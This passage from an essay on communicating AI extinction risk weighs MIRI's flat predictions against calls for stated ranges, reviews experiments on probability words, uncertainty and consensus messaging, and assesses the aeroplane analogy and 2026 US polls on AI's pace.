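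The second argument is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies to promote. The evidence for this one is better because it consists of dated documents. In October 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and he had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he worried about an arms race and hoped competing developers could cooperate. He is therefore very unlikely to have invented the fear to sell shares in 2026.

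But a sincere belief can still be good for business. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Amodei's record from 2013 isn't evidence against that claim. It also can't explain why a company chose a particular week or wording for a warning in 2026.

Alexander's third argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", is an inference about motive. It depends on companies recognizing that frightening customers and inviting government limits is bad for them, and acting accordingly. This is plausible, but companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a strategy that would hurt an industry might help its largest members. Sacks's claim that someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation is also an inference about motive, and the lost equity counts against it.

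On balance, there is strong evidence against the claim that company leaders made up the danger. That evidence doesn't rule out that their warnings also help them, or that fear of superintelligence leads to a more concentrated and less transparent industry, as Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues. Fear could have that effect even if everyone involved were sincere. Readers can check the argument by asking whom a particular law would burden.

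The same suspicion applies to reassuring estimates. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, and Huang sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer after a slowdown. Anyone quoting a personal estimate should therefore mention any employer or financial stake the speaker has, whether the estimate is alarming or reassuring.

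## Deciding how much confidence to express

People who sincerely fear AI still have to decide how much confidence to express. MIRI states its conclusion flatly. Other writers favor reporting the whole range of informed opinion, keeping extinction probabilities out of policy debates, or campaigning for a policy without arguing about timelines.

### Stating a conclusion at full strength

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained why MIRI ignores advice to be more diplomatic. She wrote that many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and that many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down version". She also thought that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, she argued that a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development is such a drastic demand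 that only "the full unvarnished message" will motivate anyone to meet it.

That last reason applies only to groups with drastic demands. A politician who puts the risk at 2% might well vote for annual safety reports, so a group that wants only those reports needn't change the politician's mind about the risk. Persuading the same politician to support a worldwide shutdown would be much harder.

The best-known product of this approach is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title omits a condition of its thesis. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares limit the thesis to superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

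Several reviewers who also fear AI thought the book overconfident. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research would happily recommend it to general readers, but in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) he complains that it switches between its conditional thesis and its unconditional title. Superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after weaker AI has changed the world and researchers have had years of practice at controlling it. Concluding that everyone would still die requires the further premise that none of this will help, and Shlegeris found almost nothing in the book to support that premise.

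In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier thinks the missing premise is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human level to far above it. If progress is gradual, people get more than one chance to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she wasn't persuaded. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions, including how hard it is to align AI and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

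The philosopher William MacAskill worries that readers who believe only a global ban can save them may neglect partial remedies or give up. He explained his position in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered his review. MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and wants people to try many partial remedies at once. He recalls a potential donor who took the risk seriously but refused to fund AI safety, having confused it with stopping AI development. He suspects that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was partly to blame, but this is one anecdote and his explanation is a guess.

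Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the most direct reply to the charge of overconfidence. In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he answers a philosophy blogger who had multiplied five probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The blogger gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then kill or disempower everyone. Harms objects that splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. The same method can also make extinction look likely. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, and a forecaster gives it a cautious-sounding 99% chance each year, the risk of extinction comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰,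 or about 63%.

Harms also distinguishes a claim from the confidence a reader should have in it. He argues that the book's claim is that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. Yudkowsky and Soares became pessimistic through years of failed attempts to find a solution. Harms writes that a non-expert who finishes one short introductory book as pessimistic as they are "is making an error".

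This is sensible advice about reading, but most people who see the title will never open the book, and they will take a flat prediction to mean that the speaker is almost certain. Shlegeris says he would support a weaker claim, that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that AI developers should have to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so. This claim would justify strict regulation without near-certainty of extinction. Even the blogger with the 2.6% estimate considers the situation dire and wants the world to do much more.

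MIRI's defenders can reply that the weaker claim isn't what MIRI believes. An organisation whose leaders are nearly sure would mislead people by telling them "we don't know".

### Stating the range

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should have broad timelines for when AI will transform the world, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed about this for years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates must think those who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although between equals, the other person should see it more clearly about half the time.

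Ord adds that many forecasters themselves have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AGI but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which excludes the earliest 10% and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

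Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his forecast to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord accepts that this undersells the forecast, but he still prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would hear as "between three and five years". He observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

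Some public arguments about timelines may not be real disagreements. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Ord believes both claims, which sound opposed only because the first speaker is stressing a possibility that would matter enormously, while the second is describing the most likely outcome.

One drawback of a wide range is that people can choose the date they like. A minister who hears "between three and 100 years" can pick 50 and do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to do this. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. People given a range should prepare for every plausible date in it, so an advocate who gives one should explain what preparing for the early dates would involve.

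Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker when the people who disagree are not equally reliable. Company leaders forecast recent AI progress better than superforecasters did, so an advocate who gives every group equal weight may produce a range of dates that is too late. Ranges also go out of date. Ord wrote before November 2026, when Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. If most other forecasters follow them, someone who still quotes Ord's range will overstate the disagreement.

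In 2023, during the first wave of publicity, a contributor to an online forum also urged caution about dates, warning that campaigners might have succeeded too soon. If AI able to cause extinction was more than ten years away, the alarm of 2023 could look silly by 2028, just as the real danger approached. The contributor wanted advocates to admit that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it was quite likely over a decade away. The contributor also wanted them to say that society needed to start work anyway, because the AI might arrive sooner and the problems would take a long time to solve.

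Readers replied that by 2033 AI would be so impressive that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf, and the contributor agreed that this was plausible or even likely. Events so far support the readers' view, since extinction warnings had far more attention in 2026 than in 2023. The suggested message also contained a forecast, and a late date can be as overconfident as an early one. An advocate who spent 2023 telling audiences that the danger was "quite likely" over a decade away would now have to explain why prominent forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

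### Giving no number

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use extinction probabilities in their decisions in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Their argument starts from the political premise that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so a forecaster whose number supports the restriction must be able to explain where the number came from.

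Most risk estimates come from past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and fatal accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

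A good theory can make up for missing data. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often one should occur from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which no comparable theory exists.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The estimates of these two subsets differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

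Track records can't show who is right, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because they barely register exaggeration of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One reports the truth. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Her habit affects only one event in 100, and under a common scoring rule it costs her at most about 0.01 points on each of those. Averaged over all events, the gap is no more than about

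0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck changes scores by far more than that, so it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster.

The calculation is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect such a habit. Their number is so large because they test the two forecasters on different questions, nearly all about fairly common events. Suppose somebody instead asked her about 500 unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of one in a million. If she gave each a 1% chance, she would expect about five to happen, and almost certainly none would. A test like this could expose people who overestimate the probability of rare events, though it still couldn't show that those who passed understood AI.

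Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection effects make the estimates too high, even among forecasters, because people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose a higher figure.

They conclude that governments should adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they welcome forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy, because people can check them.

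Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that the alternative to numbers is words, which are worse. She cites a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted common expressions of likelihood very differently. The dispute over MIRI's book offers an even clearer example. MacAskill wrote in his review that the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important", and Bensinger thought this might be a polite way of saying 1 in 10,000. MacAskill has elsewhere given a range of 1% to 10%, which is at least 100 times higher.

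Stating estimates as numbers also makes mistakes easier to spot. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" each time.

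However, numbers don't guarantee that people will understand each other. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities for events that can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that this is legitimate in principle, but they object that the particular estimates for human extinction from AI have no solid basis.

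A reader named Aryeh Englander found the weakest point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument by asking whether uncertainty also undermines their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, which they say is likely. Their best answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, but that is a political principle, not evidence that the risk is small. Someone who sees AI development as a gamble with other people's lives would put the burden on the developers.

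Officials shouldn't treat a figure such as 3% as a measurement. But a government that refuses to use any number will still act on somebody's guess, and the public will find it harder to tell whose guess it was.

### Arguing from the policy

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks advocates spend too much time on timelines. She argued in 2025 that the risk had been "too high and too close" for at least two years, so campaigners should work on solutions. She thinks an indefinite pause makes sense whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, and that a campaign that has to change with every forecast is too fragile. In her view, talk of dates frightens newcomers and leads listeners to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. She had also seen people abandon promising projects that might peak in 2029 for quicker and worse ones.

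Ord uses a forecast to reach a similar conclusion about projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. People who abandon such a project have probably mistaken the median for a deadline. They would plan better if they knew the whole distribution, which is a reason to explain timelines better rather than avoid them.

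Critics of Elmore's argument replied that most people, including many who will make the important decisions, don't yet believe that very powerful AI may arrive within a decade. Careful forecasts have helped get governments' attention. Elmore answered that advocates already have enough evidence to teach the public, and that officials will listen once the public is worried.

Her approach suits audiences who already accept that the danger is serious. It still relies on estimates, because "too high" refers to a probability and "too close" to a date. If a pause would halve the risk of extinction, and a government would accept the downsides of a pause to cut that risk by half a percentage point, then the pause is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 1%. The Tournament's median AI specialist, who puts it at 3%, should therefore support the pause, while the median superforecaster, at 0.38%,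 should oppose it.

Elmore, Narayanan and Kapoor all say they want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. Elmore concludes that a pause is needed, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there should be no restrictions, because they have different ranges in mind. An advocate who defends a policy this way should be ready to say how low the risk would have to be before the policy was no longer worthwhile.

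### Saying less than one believes

Some critics also say that advocates and their allies in AI companies are too restrained. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected supportive posts from current and former employees of AI companies and asked what had taken them so long. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's fear was common among her peers. People can also report fear honestly without giving a number, as Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did when he said that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of development frightening.

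Outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and people who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to join in. But Duleba had made the same complaint about advocacy organisations two years earlier. Hinton also usually gives the public a lower risk estimate than his own.

Nate Soares wants people to say what they really think about the danger of AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to do this with an elected official. The boldest suggestion from the guests was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start in as little as three years.

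Soares also blames restraint for the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped to draft it thought it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He asks why its supporters were requesting annual reports if they really thought that everyone might die. He admits that the episode didn't favour either explanation, because each of them could fit it to what they already believed.

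His newer evidence is how people responded to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. The praise shows that some serious people will tolerate blunt language, but not that it wins votes for a shutdown.

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that he and his colleagues, as scientists, owed the public the whole truth, including their doubts. But they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed news coverage, which favours simple and dramatic statements. He said each of them had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both. Critics have often left out that hope when quoting him, which makes him seem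 to recommend dishonesty.

Soares sees little trade-off between honesty and effectiveness because he thinks honesty about AI is also effective, though some people tell him he is trying to escape the trade-off. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), Scott Alexander, who puts his p(doom) below 25%, writes that MIRI and the moderates both sincerely believe what they say, and that both "coincidentally" think their own message is better public relations. They can't both be right about every audience, and whichever side is wrong will have to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

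### Sincerity, accuracy and calibration

The debate about confidence mixes up three duties. *Sincerity* means giving one's own view honestly. *Accuracy about others* means correctly reporting what other people think. *Calibration* means matching one's confidence to how often events happen, so that, for example, about 70% of the events a speaker gives a 70% chance do happen.

Suppose a television presenter asks a researcher how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The researcher's estimate is 60%, but she knows that most researchers surveyed give much lower figures.

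| Her answer | Sincere? | Accurate about others? |
|---|---|---|
| "About 60%, though most researchers in surveys say far less." | Yes | Yes |
| "About 60%, and most researchers agree with me." | Yes | No |
| "The typical researcher says about 5%." | No, because viewers will take it as her own view | Yes |
| "About 20%, like most researchers." | No | No |

Someone would have to check her other forecasts to find out whether she is well calibrated, because none of these answers shows that. If she privately gave each of 50 past events a 60% chance and 30 of them happened, her calibration is good, even if she misleads the presenter.

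Real speakers also meet one duty and fail another. Soares once wrote online that hardly anyone who had studied AI risk thought the danger was "really small". There is no reason to doubt that he believed this, but other readers pointed out that some informed sceptics put the risk at around 1% or less. Bensinger was sincere but inaccurate when he wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back"; MacAskill denied this, and Bensinger apologised for any misunderstanding. The executives Coxon described may tell the press only true things, but if Coxon is right, they are hiding what they think.

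With MIRI, the main dispute is about calibration. Few people doubt that its leaders are sincere, and MIRI usually presents the extinction claim as its own. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the probability of extinction at around 95% to 99%. Nobody can check that forecast in time to act on the result, so critics look at Yudkowsky's other predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that many of them were dramatic and look overconfident, though a later comment concedes that one of the examples might have to be dropped. Collier notes that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks for years and later admitted his mistake. But Bensinger points out that Yudkowsky won a bet with Paul Christiano about AI's progress in mathematics.

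This record is too short and mixed to support a forecast of 99%. A forecaster who uses that figure correctly is wrong once in 100 times, and showing that anyone is that reliable would take hundreds of similar forecasts. But the record doesn't show that the danger is small either.

MIRI could explain how its confidence differs from that of other experts without softening its own view. Its website says many experts "share our concerns", and readers may assume those experts also share its confidence. A spokesperson could say: "We think superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Many AI researchers also worry about extinction, but most of those who answer surveys think it is much less likely than we do."

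## Choosing words, comparisons and ranges the public will understand

A spokesperson who says that superintelligence would "almost certainly" kill everyone may mean 99%, but a listener may hear 80%. Psychologists have studied this kind of misunderstanding for decades, often using climate reports. They have also tested how people react to ranges and to being told that scientists agree. Few of these experiments used messages about AI, so much of the evidence available to advocates comes from other subjects.

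### Words for probability

Some organisations assign probability ranges to words such as "likely", but the ranges differ. According to the scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and 60% to 90% at NATO. Readers who don't know the scale have to guess which range the word refers to.

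People often misjudge what probability words mean. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises several experiments on the IPCC's terms. People's interpretations rarely matched the IPCC's table, and some people put the terms in the wrong order. They also took the words for extreme probabilities to mean something less extreme. If people do the same with AI risk, "very unlikely" will sound more worrying than the speaker intends, and "almost certainly" will sound less worrying.

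People differ in how they interpret words such as "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. A writer won't notice this problem by rereading a leaflet, because most people interpret a word in much the same way each time they see it.

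Experts also differ on what such words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest answer was 8%. This may be because some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. People may talk about extinction in the same way. When Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of AI takeover, he meant roughly even odds if development continues at full speed, but someone else could reasonably call a 5% risk of extinction high.

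Adding numbers helps, but how much depends on where they appear. Giving people the IPCC's conversion table made their interpretations only slightly more consistent, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) that people often ignore such guides. A number inside the sentence is harder to miss, as in their example "very unlikely (05–20%)", which is based on a scale for American intelligence reports. An advocate could write "we think it likely (about 70%)".

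### Ranges and trust

Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. The table gives the wording for unemployment and the average trust scores across all three topics. Higher scores mean more trust.

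| Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,484,000 people are unemployed | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The same, with "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The same, with a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague statement clearly lowered trust. The range had so little effect that chance could explain it.

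Researchers often measure such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range and 0.21 with a vague statement. The team then changed a live BBC News article so that some readers saw unemployment of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions about the article, the range had no detectable effect on trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people and found similar results. A range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but didn't affect trust in the source.

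The word "estimated" does little to convey uncertainty. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no less certain than people who read "116,000". Readers also trust a range more when it comes with a central figure. They trusted "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the plain number, but they trusted "between 17,000 and 215,000" less. Toby Ord's imagined policymaker might therefore respond better to "my best guess is 2038, but it could be three years away or 100" than to the range alone.

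These experiments were about present or past facts, but people dislike uncertainty when they have to make decisions about the future. Stating the uncertainty might therefore reduce trust in a forecast of AGI more than in an unemployment figure.

The ranges for unemployment figures also described the precision of a single official estimate, so those results don't show how people react to disagreement among experts. Hinton's "10% to 20%" is one person's range, and a reader who trusts Hinton can accept all of it. When a survey's answers run from 0% to 100%, the experts contradict each other, and a reader may decide that none of them knows. A writer should at least make clear which kind of range it is, because "experts put the risk at 0% to 100%" could mean that experts disagree or that each of them has no idea.

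### Telling people how many scientists agree

Climate campaigners can report a real consensus. Agreement that human activity is changing the climate is 97% to 99.9% in the relevant peer-reviewed literature, but people in Britain put it at about 65%. Correcting that mistake might make people believe in climate change, worry about it and support action.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested consensus messages on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree improved the accuracy of people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, but shifted their own beliefs by only 0.06 to 0.10. The effect on worry was 0.05, small enough to be chance, and the message didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis worked no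 better.

Two earlier meta-analyses of experiments had found similar effects on beliefs and worry. One also found that climate messages in general had no effect on support for action. Researchers have disagreed about whether the consensus message works on conservatives, and one study found that it backfired. In the 27-country experiment, the message worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists. That experiment used convenience samples, however, and 68% of the participants had a degree.

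Even a message about overwhelming consensus mostly changes what people think scientists believe. AI advocates have a harder task, because the climate message corrects a false impression of disagreement, while experts really do disagree about the risk of extinction from AI. No level of agreement like climate science's 97% exists for the probability of extinction, and a campaign that found high agreement on a milder question would have to make that difference clear.

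An accurate message about AI experts could also reduce concern. In the experiment behind *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, some participants read that only 63% of climate scientists agreed. As the title indicates, people's beliefs change with the level of agreement they perceive. Someone who assumes that all AI researchers expect disaster might worry less on learning that half of a survey's respondents said 5% or less, while learning that 47% said 10% or more might increase concern in someone who thinks only cranks worry.

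### What warnings about AI do to readers

Critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A 0.31-point rise on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

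Reading existential headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but this effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. All groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It doesn't settle the argument, because critics also fear that extinction takes up research money and lawmakers' time, which is harder to divide between two issues than a person's concern.

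Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Surprisingly, the results didn't show whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The result for society is more reliable than the one for testing, because the researchers asked the question about society in the same words both times. They asked different questions about testing before and after, so the later ones may simply have drawn more doubtful answers.

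The main experiment tested whether describing AI as if it were human affects readers' opinions. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some with phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do" and others that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Writers still have good reasons to avoid misleading words, but "thinks" is unlikely to frighten readers by itself.

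A live event had a larger effect on newcomers. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk about his book, then took questions for about 50 minutes, first from a moderator who raised counterarguments and then from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers before and after. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad bands, so it could only jump from one band to another. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

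Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. The study had no comparison group, people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and Soares was a co-author. The event probably changed some minds, but a sceptical speaker might have changed them in the opposite direction. The added confidence may be partly overconfidence, since an hour's discussion can't have settled a question on which specialists still disagree.

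Dates seem to matter less than many advocates assume. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI to be able to replace many workers by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. A fourth group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that none of the dates meaningfully changed the 2,440 participants' support for policies such as retraining or limits on automation. The university's account is inconsistent about worry, saying first that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and then that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. The researchers suggested that 2060 may have seemed more believable. The experiment was about jobs, so a near date for extinction might have a different effect.

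Making people worry is also easier than making them act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. A forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a similar result from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements. The group ran a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and measured willingness to act on an index, not as a percentage of people. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

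Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. These explanations are plausible, but Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest a simpler one, that people think extinction is less likely than other harms. Either way, if a group that mainly fears extinction campaigns on jobs because that message tests better, it can truthfully say that AI threatens jobs, but its audience won't learn why the group exists.

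The forum post also shows how findings about public opinion can change as people pass them on. It says a Seismic Foundation survey found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the foundation's survey as evidence that such concern is "holding steady" at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions, but a campaigner who used either without checking could be badly wrong about the trend.

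Participants in these AI experiments were not told how widely experts disagree. Nobody seems to have tested whether stating both halves of a survey result in one sentence alarms, reassures or confuses readers.

### The aeroplane comparison

Campaigners sometimes ask whether people would board an aircraft that half its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison shows clearly that a disaster can be unacceptable without being likely, which corrects listeners who hear "5%" and dismiss the risk because the disaster probably won't happen. Airlines complete millions of flights for every fatal crash, and passengers would refuse to board even if the chance of a crash were far below 10%.

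The aircraft comparison also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer. An aircraft maker has to show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers, rather than leaving passengers to prove that it will crash. The comparison is too mild in one way, because a nervous passenger can choose not to fly, while someone who distrusts AI would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

However, as Giansiracusa objected in 2023, estimates of aircraft risk rest on data, unlike estimates of AI risk. The comparison hides this difference. If an aircraft engineer gives a 10% chance of a crash, listeners will assume that the engineer has found a fault, which colleagues who disagree could check by inspecting the aircraft. The AI researchers' 10% is a judgement, and they have no agreed test to settle disagreements about it.

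The argument can survive a good deal of doubt about the number. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that the estimates are worthless and the true risk is zero, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the 2023 survey's median of 5% is right. The risk for that listener is

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

or one in 200, which is still far too high for a flight. But the same calculation would work for any alarming number that somebody made up, so it persuades only people who already think the researchers' guesses deserve some weight. The comparison can't supply that weight. Advocates have to do so by explaining how AI might escape human control.

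The comparison also leaves out the reasons for flying. A passenger who cancels a flight loses little, but stopping AI development could mean giving up new medicines, and a rival country might carry on anyway. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her. An AI company would probably prefer that comparison, which supports the opposite conclusion with the same number. It has a hidden assumption too, that humanity is in as much danger without AI as the patient is without surgery.

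Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war might provoke a backlash, because people may think those threats are more important or find the comparison far-fetched. Its data don't show that this happens. Most people seem to accept the comparison, since 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence making it. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed the following year.

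An honest version of the aeroplane comparison would mention that the evidence differs: "Aircraft engineers can test for faults, while AI researchers are mostly guessing, and their guesses differ enormously. But at least half of those who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or higher, and nobody would board a plane with those odds."

### American opinion in 2026

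Wording affects polls of the public as much as surveys of experts. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What companies should do about powerful AI, with the options to stop or slow down lasting "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
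| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
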